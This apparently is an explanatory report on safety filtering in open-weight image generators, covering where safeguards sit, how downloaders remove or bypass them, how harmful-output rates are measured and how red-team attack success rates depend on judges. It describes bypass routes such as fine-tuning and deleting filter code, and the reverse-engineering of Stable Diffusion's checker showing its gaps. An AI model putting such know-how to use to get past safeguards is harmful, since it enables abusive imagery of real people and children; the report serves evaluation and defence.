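# Safety filtering and harmful output rates in open-weight image generation models

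## What is an open-weight image generator, and where can safeguards sit?

An image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People can use a hosted model only through its operator's website, app or programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is a popular example. Developers of both kinds add safeguards against pornographic, violent or other harmful pictures, but users of an open-weight model can choose not to run several of them. This report covers how much more harmful imagery models produce when safeguards are weak, absent or removed.

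The answer depends heavily on what people ask for. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on seven collections of pictures that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. Given ordinary prompts, every version produced harmful images about 1% of the time. Given adversarial prompts, which people write to draw out harmful content, the versions produced them 18% to 29% of the time. The team also ran 17 published open-weight models through its mostly adversarial test set. The harmful share rose by about six percentage points per year of release between October 2022 and early 2026. That need not mean that developers have grown careless, since better and more realistic drawing pushes the measured rate up by itself. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models and supplied some of the computing power.)

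According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes openly available model parameters as a key driver of both CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent. The paper says this does not mean open-weight models are harmful on balance, and argues that developers and platforms could prevent much of the abuse without a ban on powerful open-weight models.

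### From prompt to picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are trained. The developer adds a little random noise to a picture, $x_0$, at each of $T$ steps, until the result, $x_T$, is almost entirely noise. A neural network receives the noisy versions together with the caption and learns to predict the noise or, equivalently, the clean picture.

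To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. The text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, $c$. The program then starts from fresh random noise, and the network removes some of it, using $c$ as a guide. It repeats this until a clean picture is left. Each step draws from

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c),$$

which reads: a slightly cleaner picture, given the present one and the prompt. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set and that determine what the network does with its input. Nothing in the formula concerns whether the result is acceptable. The network has learned which pictures go with which words, and if its training data held explicit or violent images, it can produce them too, sometimes without an explicit request.

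Image generators vary in design. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands. FLUX uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture. Text encoders have changed too. According to a University of Virginia course guide, FLUX.2 replaced CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, with the language model Mistral Small. Some recent generators do not remove noise at all. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) that Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Safeguards that work on partly denoised pictures do not carry over directly to such a model.

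### What a download allows

Weights are stored in an ordinary file that is no longer very large. The generator in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) has 5.6 billion parameters, which take up 11.2 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format. A compressed version runs on a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so no request has to leave the user's computer. On one mid-range card, the faster variant generates an image in under nine seconds. The company also publishes a base version for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. From the day of release, the common tools supported LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and is stored as a small added file.

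Four families appear most often in work on safety, and they are not equally fresh:

- **Stable Diffusion** stands at version 3.5, from October 2024, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes Large, Large Turbo and Medium variants.
- **FLUX** reached its third generation in 2026, with the Klein model of October as its current open release.
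- **Qwen-Image**, from Alibaba, is at version 2.1, which combines generation and editing, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reported in September.
- **HunyuanImage**, from Tencent, is at version 3.0, an 80-billion-parameter model whose release TechNode (2025) covered in September 2025.

New models quickly overtake these. *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) reported in late November that this six-billion-parameter model led the open-weight entries on one independent leaderboard. Safety testing lags behind. The model comparisons by Friedrich and colleagues and in Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) stop in early 2026, so they don't cover FLUX 3 or Qwen-Image-2.1.

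Once someone has downloaded the model file, the developer cannot see what they do with it or stop them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a developer can collect contact details and require people to accept rules of use before the download, but cannot enforce those rules afterwards. It is also hard to trace an image back to the model that made it. Some models add a faint watermark, but findings conflict on whether fine-tuning removes it. If a flaw is discovered later, nobody can recall all the copies.

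The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three ways users get around the safeguards of a downloaded model: they fine-tune it for a harmful purpose, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or undo its earlier safety training. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but they may not need the skill, because one altered copy can reach many people, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Even if a safeguard takes an expert a week to remove, less skilled users can bypass it once the expert shares the altered model.

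### Six places for a safeguard

A safeguard can act on the data before training, on the network, or on a single request. How easily a user can remove it depends largely on where it acts.

| Where the safeguard sits | When it acts | What someone who holds the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | Must retrain to add what is missing |
| Text encoder | As the model reads the prompt | Must retrain if the image network learned with this encoder; can swap it if the developer fitted it afterwards |
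| Model weights | After the main training, before release | Must retrain to undo it |
| Steering | While the picture forms | Can leave it out |
| Prompt filter | Before the picture forms | Can leave it out |
| Output filter | Before the user sees the picture | Can leave it out |

The last column applies only to people who have the files. On a hosted service, the whole system runs on the operator's servers, and users control only the words and pictures they submit.

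Suppose someone asks a program with all six safeguards for a nude picture of a named singer. The first safeguard, filtering the training images, was applied months earlier. Black Forest Labs removes pornography, several categories of nudity and known CSAM, the last in partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against online child abuse. A network that has seen few naked bodies should have more trouble drawing one, but the protection is partial because the network can combine innocent features into a harmful image. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that their classifier had flagged, the resulting model still produced harmful pictures for 16.6% of the test prompts. Users can't simply switch this safeguard off, and must train the model further to restore the missing content. Developers who decide to filter late may also have to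 retrain the model, and *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts the retraining of Stable Diffusion at more than 150,000 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

When the user submits a request, a prompt filter, which is a classifier separate from the generator, checks it. If the filter flags the request, the generator doesn't make an image. A person running the model at home can run the generator without the filter.

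A request that passes goes to the text encoder. Researchers can retrain an encoder so that the numbers it produces from harmful wording no longer lead to a harmful picture. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained this way. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, a generator trained with SafeCLIP on filtered data had a harmful output rate (the share of its images judged harmful) of 9.6%, against 14.7% with ordinary CLIP. The image network was trained only on SafeCLIP's numbers, so a different encoder would not easily work with it. If a developer instead attaches a safer encoder to a finished model, the protection is weaker because the user can put the earlier one back. Some newer designs have no separate encoder to retrain.

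The numbers then guide the network that removes the noise, and developers can build a safeguard into that network's weights. One approach is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of pictures, and their choices train a reward model, a second network that scores pictures. The developer then adjusts the generator to score higher while keeping it close to its original state. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs without a reward model. Another approach, concept erasure, changes the weights so that the model no longer depicts one chosen thing. *When Safety Collides* (2026) warns that editing the weights may also make harmless pictures worse.

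Black Forest Labs says several rounds of such targeted training reduced vulnerabilities to NCII and CSAM requests by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of its FLUX.2 models. The company commissioned those tests, and they could not directly measure how well the models resist such requests after a user fine-tunes them. Undoing the change takes further training because there is no component to delete, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people with the skill to fine-tune can often reverse such changes.

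Steering methods act while the image is being generated. Safe Latent Diffusion pushes each unfinished image away from unsafe content. SAFREE works on the prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent its meaning, and removes the part that points towards harmful meanings. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, scores that estimate for safety and adjusts the embedding accordingly. *When Safety Collides* argues that existing steering methods typically treat one kind of harm at a time, or just string the harmful keywords together, and so miss how the categories interfere with one another. Because none of these methods retrains the generator, they are easy to add and equally easy to leave out.

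Finally, an output filter, such as the safety checker in Stable Diffusion's published code, examines the finished picture. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), the main challenge in protecting open-weight image models is that prompt and image classifiers are easy to remove. For that reason, Friedrich and colleagues consider safeguards built in during training more durable for open releases. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no method that gives reliable assurance once people can freely alter and redistribute a model.

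A licence can require users to run a safety filter, but the software cannot force them to. Requirements can differ within one model family, as the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* shows. The repository includes filters for both inputs and outputs. The licence for the larger 9B models requires users to run filters or review images manually, while the company only encourages this for the 4B models. On its own hosted service, the company may apply several filters, some from outside suppliers, to prompts, uploaded images and generated images.

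An open-weight model can also run on somebody else's servers, where its users, like those of a hosted model, cannot alter the safeguards. CivitAI, a website where people share image models, offers a generator on its own pages and uses a form of concept erasure there to prevent CSAM. That protection does not apply when someone downloads a model from the site and runs it at home.

### Which pictures count as harmful

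Researchers and companies use different categories of harmful content. Friedrich and colleagues used nine: hate and harassment; violence and cruelty; sexual content; nudity; criminal planning; weapons and drugs; self-harm; cruelty to animals; and disasters or emergencies. The filters on Black Forest Labs' hosted service cover four: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and self-harm. The company's outside testers checked its open-weight models only for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

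NCII is the hardest of these to judge from a picture alone, because the harm depends on who is shown and whether that person agreed. The people who labelled the FLUX.2 test images therefore considered whether the person shown was in a state of undress and whether they could identify that person from the prompt, an uploaded photograph or general knowledge. For potential CSAM, they looked at apparent age, nudity anywhere in the image, and other sexual, suggestive, abusive or obscene features.

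An image can violate a company's policy without breaking any law. As Friedrich and colleagues note, a developer that aims to prevent only CSAM and NCII may meet its own standard and still score poorly on a test with nine categories. A good score also does not show that a model is free of illegal output. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on illegal material and could not lawfully have done so, and *Evaluation without Generation* likewise describes generating CSAM for a safety test as unlawful. Black Forest Labs reports that its testers classified outputs as potential CSAM, but does not explain the legal arrangements.

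According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a model needs the same or very similar abilities to generate consensual sexual imagery of adults as it does to generate NCII and CSAM. A developer who uses training to remove those abilities will probably also remove some of the model's ability to generate lawful nudity. A researcher who counts nude images is measuring the shared ability and cannot tell from the count how much of the output would be criminal.

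## How is a harmful output rate measured?

A harmful output rate is the probability that a judge flags a picture, given a model and a way of choosing prompts. The tester draws a prompt $q$ from a collection $D$, the generator $G$ turns it into a picture $x$, and the judge $J$, a person or a classifier, returns 1 if the picture is harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate is

$$r = \Pr\left[J(x) = 1\right], \qquad q \sim D,\; x \sim G(q).$$

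Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so testers make a limited number of pictures and report the share that the judge flagged.

Only $G$ stands for the model, so a harm rate depends on the test as well as the model, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the tester changes the prompts, the number of tries or the scoring rule, the result changes even though the model is the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as a company's written policy as an expert would apply it. Where the judge's labels differ from that standard, the rate is wrong, however large the sample.

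### Choosing the prompts

The measured rate depends heavily on the test prompts. Some request ordinary pictures, while adversarial prompts either request harmful content openly or use innocent-looking words to elicit it. The generators that Friedrich and colleagues trained failed far more often on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones.

Some well-known prompt sets fall between these types. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced one of them, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated pictures, for 26 words and phrases related to hate, violence, sexual content and four other categories. They kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each search and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. Because the search matched pictures rather than wording, the prompts often look harmless, and a text classifier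 rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Yet when the team made ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and no safeguards, their judge flagged 39% of the pictures, ranging from 34% for harassment and for illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

Real users wrote the I2P prompts, but the researchers picked the ones whose images resembled harmful keywords. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure what a typical Stable Diffusion user would have seen. It still shows that a filter checking prompts for harmful words would have missed most of the harmful images.

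An average over prompts can also hide big differences between them. In a separate experiment, Schramowski and colleagues used one short, neutral phrase about the human body and changed only the name of the country in it. They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. Overall, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%.

*T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, introduces a newer set of prompts. The team gathered prompts from public collections, used language models to sort them into categories, and selected 2,669 for testing. Of these, 1,787 concern toxic content such as violence and hate, 646 concern privacy, and 236 test for bias in how the model depicts people. The team aimed for about 300 prompts in each toxicity and privacy category, so that rare kinds of request count about as much as common ones. This helps find weak spots, but the average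 harmful output rate doesn't estimate how often users encounter harmful images.

The measured rate also depends on how harm is defined. The privacy part of T2ISafety includes public figures and intellectual property, so a picture of a Disney princess can count as unsafe. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced safe pictures for 60% of the toxicity prompts but only 34% of the privacy prompts. Combining the two scores would make the model look much worse to a reader who thinks of harm as gore or pornography.

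*ART* (2024) looked for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images, out of concern that people with no bad intentions might receive such images by accident. It used an automated system to write prompts that text classifiers rated as safe, and reported success rates of 56%, 58% and 63% on three open-weight models of the time. These rates don't measure an innocent user's risk, because the system deliberately searched for prompts that would produce harmful images. They also depend on automatic detectors, at least one of which later performed very poorly on other images.

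The opposite problem arises when a supposedly harmful prompt isn't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that other researchers had used to test language models. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. The team judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. A model that answers all ten would score badly, mostly because the test is flawed. A test of image models can have the same problem if, for example, it counts every depiction of a weapon as a violation.

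### Counting images, prompts or tries

The formula above counts images. Red-teaming studies, in which testers try to make a model produce what it should not, usually report an attack success rate instead. The definition of an attempt varies. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) generates three images for each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if at least one image is harmful.

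Suppose that each image has a probability $p$ of being harmful and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful image in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each image has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of three is harmful is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143$. For the same model, prompts and judge, a tester who counts harmful images reports 5%, while one who counts prompts with at least one harmful image reports about 14%. The gap can be much wider with more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two methods for attacking a language model, where one had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one. At 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

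In practice the increase is often smaller, because prompts differ. If one prompt in 20 always produces a harmful picture and the other 19 never do, the rates per image and per prompt are both 5%, however many times the tester tries. The figure of 14% applies only if every prompt carries the same 5% risk. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2, a language model. When they made its answers more random, the average success rate of a single try mostly stayed near 20%, but more prompts had at least a small chance of succeeding, so the share that worked at least once in 49 tries went up. Reliably converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires the results for each prompt.

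Two summaries of the same I2P pictures can differ widely. Alongside the 39%, Schramowski and colleagues report an "expected maximum" of 96%. This means that someone who runs 25 of the prompts should expect 96% of the pictures from the worst prompt to be inappropriate. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only the second would badly mislead readers.

Testers also have to decide whether to count blocked requests. If a tester sends 1,000 prompts to a hosted model, its filter blocks 900, and 10 of the 100 resulting images are harmful, the harmful output rate is 1% of requests but 10% of images. The 1% rate describes the whole system, while the 10% rate describes only what gets past the prompt filter. For an open-weight model that runs without filters, the two rates are the same.

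### When a test finds nothing

When a developer reports that a test found no harmful pictures, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of prompts. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all produce harmless pictures is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 prompts. Finding no harmful pictures in 299 prompts is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1% for that kind of prompt and that judge. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts, and for a rate below one in 10,000 it requires about 30,000.

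Kaur concludes from this arithmetic that tests of ordinary size are informative about common harms, where a clean result can even be stronger evidence than a single failure. They provide very little information about rare harms. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

Ten pictures from each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Testing also can't prove that an image model is unable to make a harmful picture, however many clean ones it produces, although a single confirmed harmful picture proves that it can. This matters especially for CSAM, because the law limits testing.

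### What the judges look for

Having people judge images is slow and expensive, and looking at harmful pictures all day is unpleasant, so most studies use classifiers instead. Two small classifiers have been especially common.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The tester decides how high the score must be and which body parts count. Schramowski and colleagues, for instance, counted only exposed genitalia. NudeNet can't detect other kinds of harmful content, such as violence or hate.

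Q16 covers a wider range of content. It uses CLIP to turn an image into a list of numbers, then checks whether these are closer to a learned reference point for morally acceptable content or to one for unacceptable content. Researchers often run both classifiers and count an image as harmful if either flags it. Schramowski and colleagues did this in 2022, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still describes the two as complementary signals.

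We need both precision and recall to evaluate such judges. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful images that the judge flags. A judge that flags every image has perfect recall but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight judges on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images that they had labelled themselves. NudeNet and Q16 together reached an F1 score of 0.665. Scores differed sharply between categories. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, counting only the judges that covered them, but the best judge scored only 0.533 on hateful images. Several judges also did worse on generated images than on photographs. The Stable Diffusion safety checker's F1 on sexual content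 fell from 0.833 to 0.727. Many of the judges had been trained on photographs, and common sources of error included artistic styles, such as oil painting, and images laid out in grids.

Image classifiers can also miss offensive words inside pictures. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on generated pictures containing such words. On pictures from FLUX, a classifier built for visual scenes caught 16% and the Stable Diffusion safety checker caught 46%, while a program that read the text and passed it to a toxicity classifier caught 91%. This weakness mattered less for older generators because they could barely spell. A test that keeps its old classifier may therefore miss offensive text that newer models can produce.

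Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words, now do much of this work. They can apply a detailed definition of harm, but their results depend on its wording. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the instruction only asked whether the picture was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when it spelled out the categories. Some researchers train such a model specifically as a judge. Li and colleagues trained one on 68,000 labelled images, raising the F1 score on their own test images from 0.551 to 0.860. However, judge models usually score highest on their developers' own data. One specialised classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 0.942 on the data set it came with and 0.500 on UnsafeBench.

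A vision-language model used as a judge may refuse to score an image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each failed to score about two in five of the sexual images that Kharlapenko and colleagues gave them. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal as a verdict of "unsafe", whereas *FVH-Bench* (2026) excludes invalid answers rather than treating them as low scores. With enough refusals, how they are counted could alone change an image model's ranking. *FVH-Bench* also uses graded scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It averages the scores from three AI judges and measures how far the average is from human ratings.

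### The RISE calibration

The most useful recent check of these judges comes from Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle. They had human annotators label about 1,300 images from several generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as harmful. They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of several automatic judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model that they had given strict written criteria and a cut-off of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

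The table shows the results for nudity, with precision first and recall second. InternVL2 is an open-weight vision-language model. The images come from four hosted generators.

| Judge | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Leonardo.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.87 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
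| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.76 |

On images from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, NudeNet was usually right when it flagged something but missed 92% of the harmful images. InternVL2 caught most of them but also flagged many harmless ones. The DALL-E 3 set had only 189 images, 53 of them harmful, which implies that NudeNet flagged just six and was right about four. With so few flags, its precision of 0.67 could easily have been quite different, but there is much less doubt that its recall was poor.

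All four judges did fairly well on Leonardo.ai, where more than half of the images were explicit. Much of what the old classifiers missed on DALL-E 3 had already passed a hosted service's filters, so blatant nudity would be scarce. An open-weight model without filters may produce more obviously explicit images. NudeNet would do better on those, so we shouldn't assume that it misses 92% everywhere.

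A judge can perform poorly even when the generator's failures are easy to see. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three judges with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%.

### How judge errors change the rate

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, 100 are harmful, so the true rate is 10%. The example assumes that the precision and recall for nudity on DALL-E 3 hold for this set.

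NudeNet finds 8 of the 100 harmful pictures. Since 67% of the pictures it flags are harmful, it must flag $8 / 0.67 \approx 12$ in total, and the tester reports about 1.2%. InternVL2 finds 79, and with a precision of 0.35 it must flag $79 / 0.35 \approx 226$. The tester reports about 22.6%. In general,

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

One tester reports a rate almost 19 times as high as the other, for exactly the same pictures.

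The assumption behind this example is a generous one. Precision depends on how common harmful images are, because a set with more harmless pictures gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In the DALL-E 3 set 28% of the images were harmful, not 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues use a version of the formula that avoids the problem:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{recall} \times r^* + f \times (1 - r^*),$$

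where $r^*$ is the true rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless images that the judge flags. The DALL-E 3 figures imply that InternVL2 flagged about 78 of the 136 images that weren't explicit violations, or 57%. If that share held in the set of 1,000, InternVL2 would report about 60% and NudeNet about 2%. The real figure for InternVL2 would probably be lower, because the RISE set deliberately included many borderline pictures. An ordinary landscape is much easier to get right.

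If the judge wrongly flags some harmless images, the measured rate stays above zero even when no image is harmful. In the I2P experiment, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of flagged images from 39% to 9%. Schramowski and colleagues say that 9% is roughly their judge's false alarm rate. A perfect safeguard might therefore have scored about the same, and the test would not have detected further improvements. The 39% was probably too high as well. If the judge missed no harmful images and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones, the true rate was about 33%.

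When a judge misses harmful images, the measured rate can be too low, which matters especially when a test finds no harmful images. Suppose a tester runs 299 prompts and gets no flags from a judge with a recall of 0.08, meaning it catches 8% of harmful images. This result rules out only true rates above about 12.5%, whereas the same result from a judge that missed nothing would rule out rates above 1%.

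Even a good judge gives very different results at different cut-offs. In a set of 582 sexual-content images, people considered 37% explicit. Gemini's precision on this set was 0.58 and its recall 0.94 at a cut-off of 0.5, while at 0.8 its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.39. These figures imply that it flagged about 60% of the images at the lower cut-off and 15% at the higher one.

When a study uses the same judge for every model, the judge's errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rate is 60% for the first system, where the judge mostly raises false alarms, and 46% for the second, where it mostly misses failures. In the RISE table, NudeNet's recall ranges from 0.05 to 0.55 across generators, which suggests that this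 is a practical risk. A comparison based on NudeNet could rank a generator as safer merely because its nudity is subtler or more painterly.

Testers can correct for some of the judge's errors. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people check the flagged images in their main nudity tests. For most other categories, they multiplied the flagged rate by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. This cut the rate for graphic violence on Google's Nano Banana 2 from 54.9% to 20.9%. Both corrections account for false alarms but not for harmful images the judge missed.

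### Earlier success rates under a better judge

Several papers on red-teaming methods had reported high success rates on hosted image generators. In 2025, the FGPI paper reported 86% on DALL-E 3, and the RPG-RT paper reported 31%. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran or rebuilt these and other methods, scored the results with each method's usual kind of judge, and then scored them again with Gemini.

The choice of judge made the clearest difference when the researchers tested their version of FGPI on an open-weight FLUX.2 model behind a moderation filter. It succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts (73%) according to the original kind of judge, but on only five (7%) according to the calibrated judge. The success rate of an older method, Curiosity, fell from 100% to zero under the calibrated judge. For RPG-RT on DALL-E 3, NudeNet counted successes on 17 of 33 prompts, while Gemini accepted three of 990 images.

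That last comparison exaggerates the fall, because the 52% is a share of prompts and the 0.3% is a share of images. If the three images came from three different prompts, the calibrated rate would be 9% of prompts, which is still far below 52%.

Some of the falls come from the target model rather than the judge. Three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when the team reproduced them on older open-weight models. On DALL-E 3, they scored zero both under human review and by their own judges. An attack that works on an open-weight model without filters may fail against a hosted service, whose operator may also have fixed the weaknesses that earlier papers described.

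The team was presenting a rival method, and they call their reproductions "best effort". They had no usable code from FGPI's makers, so a more faithful version might perform better. But the main criticism doesn't depend on a perfect reproduction. A method that learns from a judge's scores will learn to produce whatever that judge rewards, including harmless pictures that the judge misclassifies as harmful. With a weaker judge, more of the reported success will come from these misclassified pictures.

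The detectors associated with ART show how weak a judge can be. One of them had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.28 on the DALL-E 3 nudity images. Since 28% of those images were harmful, it must have flagged nearly all of them. Using such a detector as the judge would produce a success rate near 100% for almost any set of images.

### Where people disagree

People also disagree about which images are harmful, although the measurements above treat human labels as the truth. Researchers often measure how much labelers agree with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the RISE data, kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. On DALL-E 3 images, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

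Nudity is easier to label than violence because the evidence is usually visible. An annotator decides what is uncovered and how explicitly the picture shows it. People will disagree over a sheer dress or a marble statue, even though they see the same thing. Violence needs more interpretation. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that a red liquid may be blood or something harmless, depending on what surrounds it.

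Recognising hate in a picture often requires knowledge that the picture doesn't contain. The annotator may need to recognise a symbol, know which group a caricature refers to, and decide whether the picture promotes an idea or criticises it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease in a picture of a hospital but can be a sexual remark about Asian people elsewhere. Automatic judges also have difficulty with these cases. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had classified as safe, some of which contained neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

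Low agreement between annotators makes automated judges look worse than they are. Gemini's precision for hate on DALL-E 3 was 0.47, but some of its false positives were pictures that reasonable people would disagree about. Small differences in the harmful output rate, such as a fall from 12% to 10%, also may not mean much if annotators can barely agree on which pictures are hateful.

Better instructions might improve agreement between annotators. The RISE annotators were members of the research team who received very little guidance and had to choose between three labels. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, two annotators who chose only between "safe" and "unsafe" reached a kappa of 0.786. The images and categories also differed, so simpler labels may not explain the gap. Good agreement on nudity doesn't carry over to NCII, which is harder to judge from the picture alone.

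### What to ask of a published rate

A reader who comes across a figure such as "this model produces harmful images 20% of the time" should ask:

- **What were the prompts?** Find out whether they resemble ordinary use, and whether a picture that follows the prompt would really be harmful. Even a good adversarial set doesn't show how often harm occurs in real use, which takes counts from real users.
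- **What does the percentage count?** It may be a share of images, of requests or of prompts with several tries each. For prompts, look for the number of tries.
- **Which judge decided, and at what cut-off?** The study should give precision and recall on a sample that people labelled, separately for each model and category. One overall accuracy figure isn't enough.
- **How large was the test?** Count independent prompts rather than images, particularly if the result is zero.
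- **Which safeguards were running?** A rate for a hosted service with filters says little about the bare model, and the reverse is also true.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time on I2P and unsafe images about 43% of the time on the toxicity prompts in T2ISafety. These similar figures don't establish a replication, because the tests used different prompts and judges. I2P used prompts from one gallery and a combination of NudeNet and Q16, with a false alarm rate of around 9%. T2ISafety used prompts from several collections, balanced by category, and a judge that its makers had trained on their own definitions. The figures could be close because the model fails about 40% of the time on prompts of this sort, or because different errors happened to produce similar numbers. Finding out would require running one judge on both sets of images and having people check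 a sample from each.

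## What happens when an open model's filter is switched off?

Switching off an output filter leaves the generator's pictures unchanged, but the user also sees the ones the filter would have hidden. How much more harmful imagery gets through depends on how often the generator makes it and what share of it the filter caught.

### The Stable Diffusion filter of 2022

Researchers have studied the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 more closely than most such filters. Its developers published the code but did not document it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the version 1.4 checker operates.

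The checker runs once the picture is finished. It passes the picture through CLIP, which turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, a program can compare these numbers with the embedding of a written phrase. The checker stores the embeddings of 17 phrases, each standing for a concept that the developers wanted to block. It compares them with the picture by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, point in the same direction:

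$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the two have little in common. Each concept $c_i$ has its own threshold $t_i$. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$, the checker replaces the picture with a black one when

$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for any } i = 1, \dots, 17.$$

The checker also stores three "special care" concepts. If a picture resembles one of these, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the picture, though the resemblance alone isn't enough to block it.

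The published code contained only the embeddings, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues compared these embeddings with those of many candidate words, which let them recover 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and come very close on the other two. All 17 referred to nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts referred to children. None covered violence or gore, and the team easily generated violent pictures, including some of children. Some sexual content also passed the filter, including about half of the explicit pictures generated from one test prompt.

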